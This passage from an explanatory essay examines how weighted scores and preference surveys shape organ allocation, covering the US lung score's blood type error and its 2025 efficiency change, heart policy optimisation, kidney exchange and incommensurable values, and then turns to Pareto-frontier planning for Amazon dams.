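Dividing each result by their sum gives weights of 56, 32 and 12 per cent. The computer also calculates how badly the answers conflict, so that an analyst can ask again. The analyst then combines all the participants' weights.

The method is easy for participants, but "urgency is four times as important as distance" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how much of each. Swing weighting addresses this by asking people to compare specific differences in urgency and distance. Participants also judged kinds of patients without seeing how many people would live or die as a result. A later project on heart transplants asked about outcomes instead.

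Participants favoured children, survival before and after the transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match. They gave low priority to efficiency, except for those who worked at organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals. A separate analysis estimated that weights of 81 per cent for distance, 10 per cent for medical priority, 5 per cent for blood type and 4 per cent for age would best reproduce the old rules for adult donors. By contrast, one of the two scenarios closest to the participants' answers gave 6 per cent to efficiency and 31 per cent to children.

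The committee treated these answers as a starting point. To see what different weights would do, it used simulations run by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the national data. This table shows the results with equal weights on survival before and after the transplant.

| Simulated outcome | Old rules | Efficiency 10% | Efficiency 15% | Efficiency 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
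| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance from donor to patient (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Recipients who died within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 24.1% |

Doubling the weight on waiting-list survival relative to post-transplant survival reduced deaths on the list further, to 231 with efficiency at 10 per cent. The committee kept the weights equal because, according to Miller, that gave the best survival across both periods combined.

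A simulation shows the results of one set of weights at a time. Ted Papalexopoulos, Dimitris Bertsimas and Nikos Trichakis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied machine learning to simulation data so that committee members could see how outcomes change as a weight changes. One of their curves plotted total deaths against median travel distance for different efficiency weights. Lowering a high weight saved many lives for little extra travel, but lowering an already low weight saved few lives and added a lot of travel. The committee used the curve to narrow the choice of weight to between 10 and 20 per cent.

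Another chart showed how often children got transplants as the weight given to being a child changed. Below 10 per cent, their chances varied a lot and were sometimes poor, and above 20 per cent, extra weight made little difference. The committee chose 20, at the cautious end, because the public had ranked children so high. Members could judge weights by their results, as people do when they choose from a frontier, but they saw only the outcomes that the researchers plotted. The MIT data came from patients listed between 2009 and 2011 and recorded neither antibodies nor earlier organ donation, so the committee could not use the curves to set 10 of the 100 points.

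The OPTN also published an online dashboard that let anyone change the weights and see how patients moved up or down sample lists. It consulted the public on the general idea in 2019 and 2020, and on the full proposal from August to October 2021.

### The blood type O error

People with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. People with type AB can accept lungs from donors of any blood type. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new score removed that priority so that a very sick type A patient could get type O lungs ahead of a healthier type O patient. It also added points for blood type to keep access fair.

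Those points came from a steep curve. If x is the share of donors that a patient's blood type rules out, the rating is (100ˣ − 1)/99. For type O, x is 0.5 and the rating is 0.091, so a type O patient got 5 × 0.091 = 0.455 points. The committee used the same curve for antibodies and height, so that a patient who could accept half of all donors would get the same points whatever the reason. The curve gives most of its points to patients who can accept very few donors. Antibodies can rule out nearly every donor, but no blood type rules out much more than half, so no patient could get close to the full 5 points for blood type.

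The 2021 proposal disclosed that the blood type scale "never awards the full points available". It also said that type O patients would get less than 50 per cent of them, though the actual figure was 9 per cent.

The committee had considered giving type O patients more points. It decided against this because the registry's simulation predicted that their transplant rate would rise under every set of weights, so extra points seemed likely to harm everyone else. But the simulation wrongly allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so it counted transplants for type O patients that could never take place (Swanner, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023).

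| | Three months before the new score | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Their share of all lung transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list throughout, but transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients also waited longer and were sicker than other patients by the time they got lungs, although they had been no sicker when they joined the list.

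The committee found the problem within four months because its monitoring plan included a count of transplants by blood type. The managers of the British liver scheme noticed their cancer problem in a similar way. The lung committee received the count in July 2023, when the heads of transplant programmes were also reporting growing queues of type O patients. The registry's staff then investigated why the simulation had been so far off and found the error.

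To correct the score, the committee could raise blood type's weight or change its scale. On the old scale, even a weight of 20 per cent would have given type O patients only 1.8 points, and it would have reduced the influence of every other attribute. The committee's leaders compared eleven scales, and the committee chose one that gives 5 points to type O, 2.24 to type B, 0.30 to type A and none to type AB. A straight-line scale would have given more to types A and B, but it increased the estimated median distance to 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale. The public had two weeks to comment, and the correction took effect on 27 September 2023. The corrected score would put Ruth ahead of Carl, by 37.6 points to 36.9.

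### Results of the correction

In *Lung Continuous Distribution*, Weiss and Weibel (2024) compared the three months before the correction with the three months after. Transplants for type O patients rose from 320 to 357, and the share of type O lungs that went to type O patients rose from 77 to 89 per cent. Monthly transplants for these patients had already been rising since the spring, so part of the increase probably had other causes.

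Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about 2,800 adults on the list in the six and a half months before the correction with a similar number afterwards. After adjusting for differences in patients' health, height, antibodies and transplant centre, they found that the transplant rate for type O patients had risen by 29 per cent. It went from 40 to 52 per cent of the rate for comparable type A patients before the correction.

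Lyden and colleagues then made an exploratory estimate of what would have happened if the corrected scale had applied from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, and about five fewer of them would have died or become too ill for surgery. About five more type A and type B patients would have died or become too ill, so the total would have stayed at roughly 105. If the estimate is right, the case for the correction rests on fairness between blood types, because the correction would not have lowered that total.

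The correction also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients. Patients 175 cm tall got transplants at 1.65 times the rate of patients 160 cm tall before the correction and 1.42 times the rate afterwards, although the points for height hadn't changed. Because the score is a sum, changing how one attribute is scored alters how much the others matter, and Lyden and colleagues warn that the direction of these side effects can be hard to predict.

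### Nominal weight and actual effect

A weight is the most points that an attribute can add. The ranking depends on how far patients' points differ, and for one attribute that difference cannot exceed

W × (highest rating − lowest rating),

counting only ratings that patients actually get. For being under 18, this comes to 20 points. For blood type on the first scale, it came to 0.455. On paper being a child counted four times as much as blood type, and in practice it could count 44 times as much.

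There is a milder version of the same gap for urgency. In the data that Lyden and colleagues used, the median patient before the correction could expect to live 329 of the next 365 days without a transplant, which is worth about 0.4 of the 25 urgency points on the score's curve. So for around half the patients on the list, urgency adds less than half a point, while having type O blood now adds 5. The committee had good reasons for keeping most of the urgency points for people close to death, but a reader who saw 25 points listed for urgency and 5 for blood type would probably expect urgency to matter more for a typical patient.

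Publishing the score made these figures easy to check. Anyone could multiply 5 by 0.091, whereas Sarah Meredith needed a web calculator to see how her age affected her British liver score. Publication also made the correction simple to debate, since the committee could set out each option as four numbers. But nobody could find the simulation's error from the published weights, and the simulation was the committee's main reason for thinking 0.455 points would be enough.

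Two years later, type O patients were still behind. OPTN (2025), a summary of the committee's meeting on 14 October 2025, reports that transplant rates had risen for every blood type since before the new score, but least for type O. Changing the scale again could do little, because type O patients already got the maximum 5 points. New simulations suggested that giving blood type more weight would narrow the gap without raising total deaths or travel distance. The committee planned to propose a change along these lines, but two days after the meeting the OPTN's board asked it to work on something else.

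### More weight on efficiency in 2025

The board was concerned that many lungs were not going to the patients at the top of the list. Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip patients and offer an organ to someone further down, which the OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. Even a perfectly fair score has no effect when organisations don't follow the ranking. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, had found that the practice became more common after the new lung score began. About 15 per cent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

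HRSA suspected that the score had made offers too complicated. After the score was introduced, the median number of transplant programmes represented among the top 25 patients rose from about 8 to 15, according to the 30 October meeting summary from OPTN (2025). The first programme has an hour to answer, and each later offer can add half an hour, so reaching the twentieth patient can take more than 11 hours. A donor's family or hospital may not be able to wait that long. Giving efficiency more weight would move nearby patients to the top of the list and might reduce the number of programmes to contact.

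Committee members doubted that the score was causing the skipping. Most of it happened early in the list, before the organisations had contacted many programmes, and a few organisations accounted for most cases. One representative said their organisation had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year, four of them because the hospital or the family ran out of time. The committee wanted OPTN to deal with the organisations that skipped patients most often and bring in measures it had already approved, such as better filters for unsuitable offers. It also opposed any change to the score that increased deaths on the waiting list in simulations. In effect, the committee treated those deaths as a limit, while the board was weighing them against efficiency.

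In the first simulations, which used the existing distance scales, giving efficiency more weight shortened journeys but probably increased deaths and worsened type O patients' access. The committee therefore looked at the scales as well as the weights. In the 13 November summary from OPTN (2025), the vice chair, Dennis Lyu, cited the blood type correction as evidence that changing a scale can have a large effect. Every patient within 1,000 nautical miles was getting about 70 per cent of the efficiency points, so those points did little to separate them.

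Four days later the committee had simulations of three new scales, which OPTN (2025) summarises. The option that members disliked least raised the weight to 15 per cent and let the rating fall to 25 per cent between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. The simulations predicted that:

- the median number of programmes among the top 25 patients would fall from 16 to 14
- lungs would travel about 100 nautical miles less
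- transplant rates for type O patients would hardly change
- deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, by less than the margin of error
- children and the shortest patients might get slightly fewer transplants.

Much of this option's effect comes from the change in scale. Under the old scales, a patient 1,000 miles from the donor lost roughly 3 points to one very near the donor (30 per cent of 10). With the new scale and weight, the gap would be about 11 points (75 per cent of 15). Someone told only that the weight on efficiency was rising from 10 to 15 per cent would badly underestimate the change.

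The change was meant to make organisations skip fewer patients, but the simulations could not estimate whether it would. One participant said that modelling non-compliance would mean predicting human behaviour. The committee used the number of programmes near the top of the list as a proxy, and that number fell only slightly, from 16 to 14. A registry representative warned that the change could increase skipping if hospitals tried to make up for the access their short and type O patients had lost.

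HRSA's representatives replied that the predicted rise in deaths was small and partly speculative, since the model relied on data from a year when many lungs were offered out of sequence. They argued that skipping patients on the list also harms patients and exposes the OPTN to lawsuits, which use up money meant for patients. They added that the OPTN could review the results after about two months and adjust the policy. But the registry representative pointed out that deaths on the lung list are rare enough that a real increase might not show up so soon. Patients could also become much sicker while waiting without adding to the count of deaths.

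Twelve committee members voted to change nothing until they had monitored the situation longer, and the summary records no votes for any other option. Lyu then asked which of the three scales they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the 15 per cent option and three abstained.

By the time the board met on 20 November, skipping had fallen close to its level before the 2023 score, according to the board's summary (OPTN, 2025). Some board members worried that the improvement would last only while people were being watched. The board voted 30 to 2 to raise efficiency's weight in the score to 15 per cent, using an emergency procedure that lets public comment come after a change takes effect.

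The five extra points came from every other attribute in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the new weights as 23.61 each for survival on the waiting list, survival after the transplant and patient access, and 14.17 for biology. The proportional cut was one choice among several, although it sounds neutral. At the 13 November meeting someone had suggested taking all the points from survival after the transplant, which would probably not have affected deaths on the waiting list. The weight for blood type fell from 5 to 4.72, five weeks after the committee had planned to strengthen it. The new weights alone would put Carl back ahead of Ruth, by 39.9 points to 39.4, and a steeper distance scale would probably widen his lead.

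Patient groups objected to both the decision and the process. In a February 2026 letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the policy had gone ahead "without clear public communication, patient engagement, or implementation guidance". Because the score is public, the groups could identify which points had moved and ask for them to be restored, but they could not check the main claim behind the change, that it would lead organisations to follow the list.

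The new weights took effect in May 2026, together with a single distance scale that replaced the two older ones. The OPTN acknowledges that these changes will not completely stop allocation out of sequence. At the board's meeting on 21 May, its president, John Magee, announced the start of public comment (OPTN 2026). At the 5 June meeting, a board member asked for figures on skipping by type of organ, to help judge the lung change. Sarah Laskey of HRSA answered that the agency was still developing such reporting (OPTN 2026). Under the board's resolution, the change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

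## Heart transplants in the United States: asking people which outcomes they want

The public exercise behind the US lung score asked people to compare attributes such as urgency and distance. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to compare the outcomes that two whole allocation policies would produce. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each outcome, then had a computer search for a policy that scored well on those weights.

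The researchers, a group of computer scientists and heart surgeons, argue that asking people about individual patients confuses means with ends. Someone who wants urgent patients to come first may really want fewer deaths, and there may be a better way to prevent them. The researchers think people should say what the system ought to achieve, and an optimiser should be used to work out how. The United States is reviewing its rules for allocating hearts and is considering a points score like the one for lungs.

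### A question about two policies

Clinical experts helped the researchers choose six objectives. A question looked like this:

| Outcome | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival among listed patients who get no transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 62.6% | 57.2% |
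| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 |

Hard-to-match patients are those with type O blood or with antibodies against more than half of donors. The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

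Some of these objectives are arguably means to others. Distance matters largely because a heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a long journey makes the heart more likely to fail. If the estimate of years gained includes that risk, the total counts it twice.

### How an answer rules out weights

The method assumes that each person has a linear utility, a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the questions are meant to find them.

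Suppose there are only two objectives, years of life gained (on a scale from 5 to 22 years) and waiting-list survival (on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent). The scales come from the study, but the policies are invented. If w is the weight on years of life, the weight on survival is 1 − w.

| Policy | Years gained (on the scale) | Survival (on the scale) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11.8 (0.4) | 70% (0.4) | 0.4 |
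| Q | 8.4 (0.2) | 80% (0.6) | 0.6 − 0.4w |
| R | 10.1 (0.3) | 65% (0.3) | 0.3 |

If a participant prefers P to Q, her w must be above 0.5, because only then is P's score of 0.4 higher than Q's score of 0.6 − 0.4w. This rules out half of the possible weights. She then chooses between R and Q, which score the same when w is 0.75. If she prefers Q, her w is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so after seven answers it is less than 0.01 wide.

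With six objectives, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region, and each answer rules out part of it. The software finds a central point in the remaining region and makes up two policies that would score the same there, so that choosing either one rules out a large part of what remains. The policies differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. If the participant answers "too close to call", the software keeps only the weights that give the two policies almost the same score.

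This first phase lasts for up to 30 questions. It usually narrows the weights quickly, but it can stall, and there is no way to know in advance how many questions it will need. The second phase has a guarantee on the number of questions. The software creates a grid of millions of imaginary policies, each with six scores whose squares add up to 1. The policy a person likes best then has scores in the same proportions as her weights, so finding her favourite also finds the weights. The software takes a small sample, asks her to compare policies until it can sort them, and works out which others on the grid cannot be her favourite. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining grid.

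The guarantee assumes that people answer consistently. In simulations with large random errors in the answers, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, but the target was 0.05. An alternative method needed about as many questions and was less robust to such errors.

### Why the method assumes a weighted sum

Preferences could take many other forms. For example, someone might want survival above a certain level before considering any other outcome. Zilberstein and colleagues justify their assumption partly with a proof that no method can handle every possible preference with a reasonable number of questions.

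The proof assumes only that people never object to getting more of any objective. It uses outcomes that have the same positive score on half of the objectives and zero on the rest. There are 20 such outcomes for six objectives and 184,756 for twenty. Each is better than any other on at least one objective, so a person could find any collection of them acceptable and the rest unacceptable, and learning her opinion of one reveals nothing about her opinion of another.

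Suppose two people each have a private list of acceptable outcomes, and a computer has to find one that both accept. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that checking whether two such lists overlap can require communication proportional to the number of possible entries, which grows exponentially with d. An answer chosen from three options carries at most about 1.6 bits, so the number of questions must grow exponentially too.

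So with many objectives, any short questionnaire has to simplify people's preferences before the first question, by assuming something about their shape. But the proof does not show that a weighted sum is the right assumption. It concerns the worst case, and there are only six objectives here. A method could also allow for minimum levels or curved rating scales without allowing for every possible preference.

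### What 26 people chose

The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people completed it, of whom 14 had doctorates and 16 were 35 or younger. They each answered 17 to 74 questions, 39.8 on average. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers note that the country has about as many large transplant centres as the survey had respondents, but the centres' patients and staff might answer differently from academics. People who thought the outcomes could not be traded against each other may also have been more likely to give up.

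Each person who finished then answered ten more questions, which the researchers used to check the weights. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent excluding the "too close to call" answers. The figure rises to 93.6 per cent if wrong predictions count as correct when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other.

Language models, which are not limited to weighted sums, predicted people's answers no better than the weighted sum did. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these participants' answers and explanations to three models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a small Mistral model, and asked them to predict each person's ten check answers. The weighted sum got 82.3 per cent right. The models got between 65 and 73 per cent right on their own, and at most 79.2 per cent when they also saw the person's estimated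 weights. This supports using the weighted sum to predict answers, but the best language model result was only four correct answers behind out of 130, and stronger models were available.

The researchers combined the answers by averaging everybody's weights. Maximising the resulting score is the same as maximising the participants' average utility, so a small gain for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few. Averaging also hides disagreement. The average weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16, which suggests that a few people cared about this a lot and many hardly at all. The researchers mention that other ways of combining preferences could put more emphasis on fairness.

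### From weights to a policy

The current rules sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and rank patients within each tier by waiting time. To find an alternative, Zilberstein and colleagues first calculated which patients should have received each heart from January to March 2019, given full knowledge of which donors and patients would come later. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge, and tested it in a simulation based on real records from April to December.

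| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Years of life only | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
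| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| **Score** | | **0.308** | **0.430** | **0.441** | **0.466** |
| **Share of the perfect-foresight score** | | **0.66** | **0.92** | **0.95** | **1.00** |

The optimised policy does better than the current one on everything except distance. About nine tenths of its lead in the score comes from years of life, and a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain scores 0.92. The optimised policy scores 0.03 higher than that because it also reflects the participants' other preferences, mainly by giving more transplants to patients from disadvantaged areas. The years gained are estimates from statistical models, and the optimised policy also uses such estimates to choose patients, so errors in the models could make it look better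 than it is.

Waiting-list survival has the second-largest weight but almost no influence, because it varies by only 0.3 percentage points across the four columns. Participants had compared imaginary policies in which it ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Because the policies were imaginary, the researchers can reuse the weights when medicine or the supply of donors changes, but the weights may reflect differences that no real policy can produce.

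The ratios also depend on where the scales start. If survival had been scored from 0 per cent instead of 50 per cent, with each percentage point worth the same as before, the policies would rank in the same order, but the ratios would be 0.79 and 0.97 instead of 0.66 and 0.95.

Most importantly, the ratios cover only the six objectives in the questions, so a policy could score 1.00 and still do badly on things they leave out. The current rules give some credit for time spent waiting, which many people may consider fair. None of the six objectives measures whether patients get their turn, so the optimised policy can ignore this without lowering its score, and the current policy gets no credit for it. Quality of life and transparency are missing too. Patients can look up a table of tiers, but they would find a neural network's ranking much harder to check. The simulation also covers only adults.

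### Asking which patient should come first

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the kind of question that the heart researchers reject. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own are willing but incompatible. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie, and Freedman and colleagues wanted to use public opinion to break the ties.

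The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should affect priority. Age, health-related behaviour and general health ranked highest. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. People chose the young, healthy patient who rarely drank in 94 per cent of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4 per cent.

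The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people choose patient i over patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The top patient got a score of 1 and the next got 0.236. A large gap in scores means that people agreed about whom to choose, and they might agree just as strongly about a small difference. The scores therefore don't show that people thought saving the first patient was four times as important. People also hadn't been asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. For these reasons, Freedman and colleagues used a strict priority order, with the number of transplants first and the scores deciding only between solutions with the same number.

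In simulations, about 62 per cent of patients got a match with or without the scores. With the scores, though, the most favoured kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Making the scores almost equal, while keeping their order, hardly changed the results. Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others usually found a match anyway. Participants could not have foreseen this by comparing two patients, but a question about outcomes could have shown it to them.

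Questions about patients have the advantage of letting people object to the grounds for a decision. For example, most participants did not accept race as a reason for priority, and the researchers dropped any attribute that more people rejected than supported. In the heart survey, people could ask for more years of life per heart, but they could not object to the patient characteristics that an optimiser might use to achieve this. If people care about how patients are chosen as well as about the outcomes, a survey needs both types of question.

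### Values without an exchange rate

The heart survey assumes that everyone has a rate at which they would exchange years of life for access to transplants. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no such rate. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes options as "on a par" when people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, but most people torn between them would still be torn. In the New Statesman (2021), Chang wrote that even government policies can be on a par.

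A single score can't represent two policies as on a par, because the smallest improvement to either one breaks a tie. The heart survey treats "too close to call" as a near-tie and uses it to narrow the weights. If a participant meant that the two policies were on a par, the survey would have recorded her refusal to name an exchange rate as evidence of a particular rate. People answered "too close to call" on only 12 of the 260 check questions, so the problem may be small. But they may also have picked a side because the survey asked them to.

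Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices instead of settling them. Chang accepts tossing a coin when the options are uncertain or cannot be compared at all, but not when they are on a par. In that case, Chang argues, a machine should "halt its processing and await human input", because a person can commit to one option and so give themselves a reason to choose it.

Chang's idea concerns one person's choice, but a whole society would have to choose how to allocate organs. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend the idea to groups, whose members have different interests and unequal power. They conclude that such choices are political, and that developers should give the people affected ways to deliberate and dissent. Averaging 26 sets of weights does not give people a way to do either.

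### Replies to the objection

Because donor hearts are scarce, someone has to decide who gets each one, and that decision can't wait for a public debate. But having to choose doesn't prove that the values involved can be measured on a single scale. A person who has to choose between two careers can pick one without showing that it's better. Similarly, suppose a patient in a kidney exchange could swap donors with either of two others. If nobody specifies which of the two should come first, the computer still picks one, and Freedman and colleagues point out that its choice depends on details of the software.

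Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that optimisers cannot identify hard choices. Finding the Pareto frontier doesn't help, because when two options are both on it, one may be clearly preferable, they may be equally good, or neither may be true. But Wang doubts that machines should always stop and ask. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, and people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to identify the hard ones.

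Wang suggests giving a machine several weighted sums, each using weights a reasonable person could hold. If the same option scores highest on every sum, the machine chooses it. If different options score highest, the choice is hard. In the earlier two-objective example, suppose any weight on years of life from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable. One policy gains 1.7 more years per heart, and another has waiting-list survival 7.5 points higher. With a weight of 0.5, the second policy wins because its weighted advantage is 0.075 and the first's is 0.05. With a weight of 0.7, the first wins by 0.07 to 0.045. Adding a tenth of a year per heart to the first policy's gain changes neither result, just as a small pay rise does not settle the choice of career. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one set of weights. Someone would still have to decide which weights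 are reasonable.

Stopping to ask people is much more practical when the decision is about policy. Wang describes a study of liver allocation in which each candidate rule ranked patients automatically, but the researchers left the choice between efficient rules to policymakers. Committees can spend months on this choice, and the rule they adopt then ranks patients for each organ within minutes.

Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, objects instead to exchange rates that nobody has checked against people's preferences. Cost starts as one consideration among several, but once an analyst puts prices on the others, they count only as amounts of money. If a project brings one group €1 million and costs another €1 million, the total is zero, but the second group may not accept the loss. Using points instead of euros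 doesn't solve this, because a point on one 0-to-100 scale may not be worth the same as a point on another.

Wolfert's remedy is to measure how much each person values each level of each outcome, exclude options that anyone finds unacceptable, convert the measurements to a common scale, and maximise their weighted sum. This method still trades outcomes against each other, but at rates that come from the people concerned. It doesn't answer Chang, since people have no settled preference to measure between options that are on a par. Whether a common scale makes two people's preferences comparable is also debatable. The heart study meets Wolfert's standard fairly well in taking its rates from participants and testing them on new questions, but less well in assuming that each extra unit of an outcome is always worth the same and that good results on one objective can make up for any result on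 another, however bad.

How much the dispute matters depends on which policies people are comparing. If the simulation is right, the optimised policy scores better than the current one under almost any reasonable weights, and only someone who cared much more about distance than about years of life would disagree. The choice is harder between the optimised policy and the one that considers only years of life. The optimised policy yields about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart, but raises the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas by 5.4 percentage points. A committee could choose from those two figures without claiming to know what a year of life is worth in any other case.

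## Amazon dams and radiotherapy: showing people the whole range of trade-offs

People in the heart survey gave waiting-list survival a large weight, although it barely differed between the policies the researchers later simulated. Planners can avoid this mismatch by computing the frontier first and then asking people to choose from it. Researchers have done this for hydroelectric dams in the Amazon basin, and some radiotherapy clinics do it for individual patients.

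### Choosing among 509 dams

Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, counted 158 dams that were operating or under construction in the basin and 351 more that governments and companies had proposed. A plan is any selection from these 509 dams, so there are 2⁵⁰⁹ possible plans, or about 10¹⁵³. The researchers looked for the least harmful plans at every level of generating capacity, using five environmental objectives:

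- keep rivers connected, so that migrating fish and riverboats can get through
- let sediment travel downstream, where it builds floodplains and feeds farms and fisheries
- hold back as little of the natural flow as possible
- avoid places with many fish species, especially species found in few other places
- limit greenhouse gases from reservoirs, some of which emit as much as fossil-fuel plants producing the same electricity.

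About 30 million people in the region rely on these rivers. The researchers chose the five objectives partly because they could estimate each one at every site.

### How the algorithm approximates the frontier

Nobody can check 10¹⁵³ plans one at a time. *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier* (Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues, 2018) describes a faster method that uses the way rivers branch. A river system is like a tree with its root at the sea, and each possible dam separates the part above it from the part below. The algorithm starts at the headwaters and works downstream, discarding bad combinations of dams as it goes.

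In an invented example, a 100 km tributary has two possible dam sites, and the only objectives are energy and the length of river that fish can reach from the sea.

| Dams on the tributary | Energy | River open to fish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 km |
| Upper dam only | 5 | 60 km |
| Lower dam only | 4 | 50 km |
| Both | 9 | 50 km |

Building only the lower dam is worse than building only the upper dam on both objectives. Whatever happens in the rest of the basin, planners could improve any plan that includes this option by replacing the lower dam with the upper one. The algorithm can therefore delete "lower dam only" and every basin-wide plan that includes it.

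The remaining combinations still multiply quickly, so the algorithm also rounds the scores and keeps only one of several combinations whose rounded scores match. This loses some plans, but within a known limit. If an efficient plan scores zᵢ on objective i, the results will include a plan that scores at least (1 − ε)zᵢ on every objective. With ε at 0.1, that is at least 90 per cent of each score. Wu and colleagues got these results for the whole basin:

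| Objectives | ε | Plans found | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, connectivity | 0 (exact) | 38,459 | 4.8 hours |
| Energy, connectivity | 0.001 | 3,095 | 73 seconds |
| Energy, connectivity, earthquake risk | 0.1 | 19,955 | 1.7 hours |
| Energy, connectivity, earthquake risk | 0.25 | 1,976 | 59 seconds |

They also proved that the number of plans left after rounding grows at most in proportion to (n/ε)ᵐ, where n is the number of river sections and m the number of objectives. With 468 sections and ε at 0.1, each extra objective can multiply that upper limit by 4,680. The actual number of plans grows much more slowly, but six objectives are still too many. In *Efficiently Approximating High-Dimensional Pareto Frontiers for Tree-Structured Networks* (2023), Bai, Shi and colleagues ran the algorithm on all six for more than ten days and had to set ε at 1.25 for the whole basin, which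 makes the guarantee meaningless because 1 − ε is below zero.

Bai and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2022 study, got better plans by solving many smaller problems and merging the results. Some included energy and only two of the environmental objectives. Others combined environmental objectives into weighted sums, which miss efficient plans in the hollow parts of a frontier. The frontier between energy and connectivity on the Tapajós, a large tributary of the Amazon, has hollow parts. So even a method meant to avoid reductions has to use some when there are six objectives.

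### Plans that are good for one objective

The best plans for connectivity put many dams high in the Andes, far from the sea, where each one cuts off little of the river network. But rivers from the Andes carry most of the Amazon's nutrient-rich sediment, so the best plans for sediment rarely include those dams. Among plans that generate 80 gigawatts, the best one for connectivity would trap far more sediment than the best one for sediment. Flecker and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the proposed dams appear in every efficient plan for one environmental objective and in none for another.

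With all six objectives, the algorithm found about 30 efficient plans at 80 gigawatts, and their environmental effects differed widely. There are almost certainly many more, since it had found 38,459 efficient plans across all capacity levels when it considered only energy and connectivity. Gordon Holtgrieve, an ecologist not involved in the study, noted that no plan was good on every environmental objective, according to Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022).

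Fewer dams also appeared in most of the efficient plans when objectives were added. Puzzoli (2025), in the *Evo 2025* abstracts, optimised Amazon dams for energy and carbon emissions only, and described a "solid" core of efficient dams as a good starting point for decision-makers. Flecker and colleagues' results suggest that this core could change considerably if sediment or fish were also objectives.

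Which dams appear in the efficient plans also depends on the area that planners consider. When the researchers optimised the Tapajós alone for energy and sediment, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the efficient plans. When they optimised the whole Amazon basin, 142 did. The Tapajós carries little sediment, so its dams seem to do little harm compared with dams in the Andes.

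### What uncoordinated building cost

The Amazon lost less than 10 per cent of its river connectivity between 1914, when the first dam went up, and 2012. Builders then completed three very large dams by 2016, two on the Madeira and one, Belo Monte, on the Xingu. Fragmentation of the river network increased by nearly 40 per cent within a decade. Flecker and colleagues calculated that coordinated planning could have produced up to four times as much hydropower as the existing dams, with no greater loss of connectivity.

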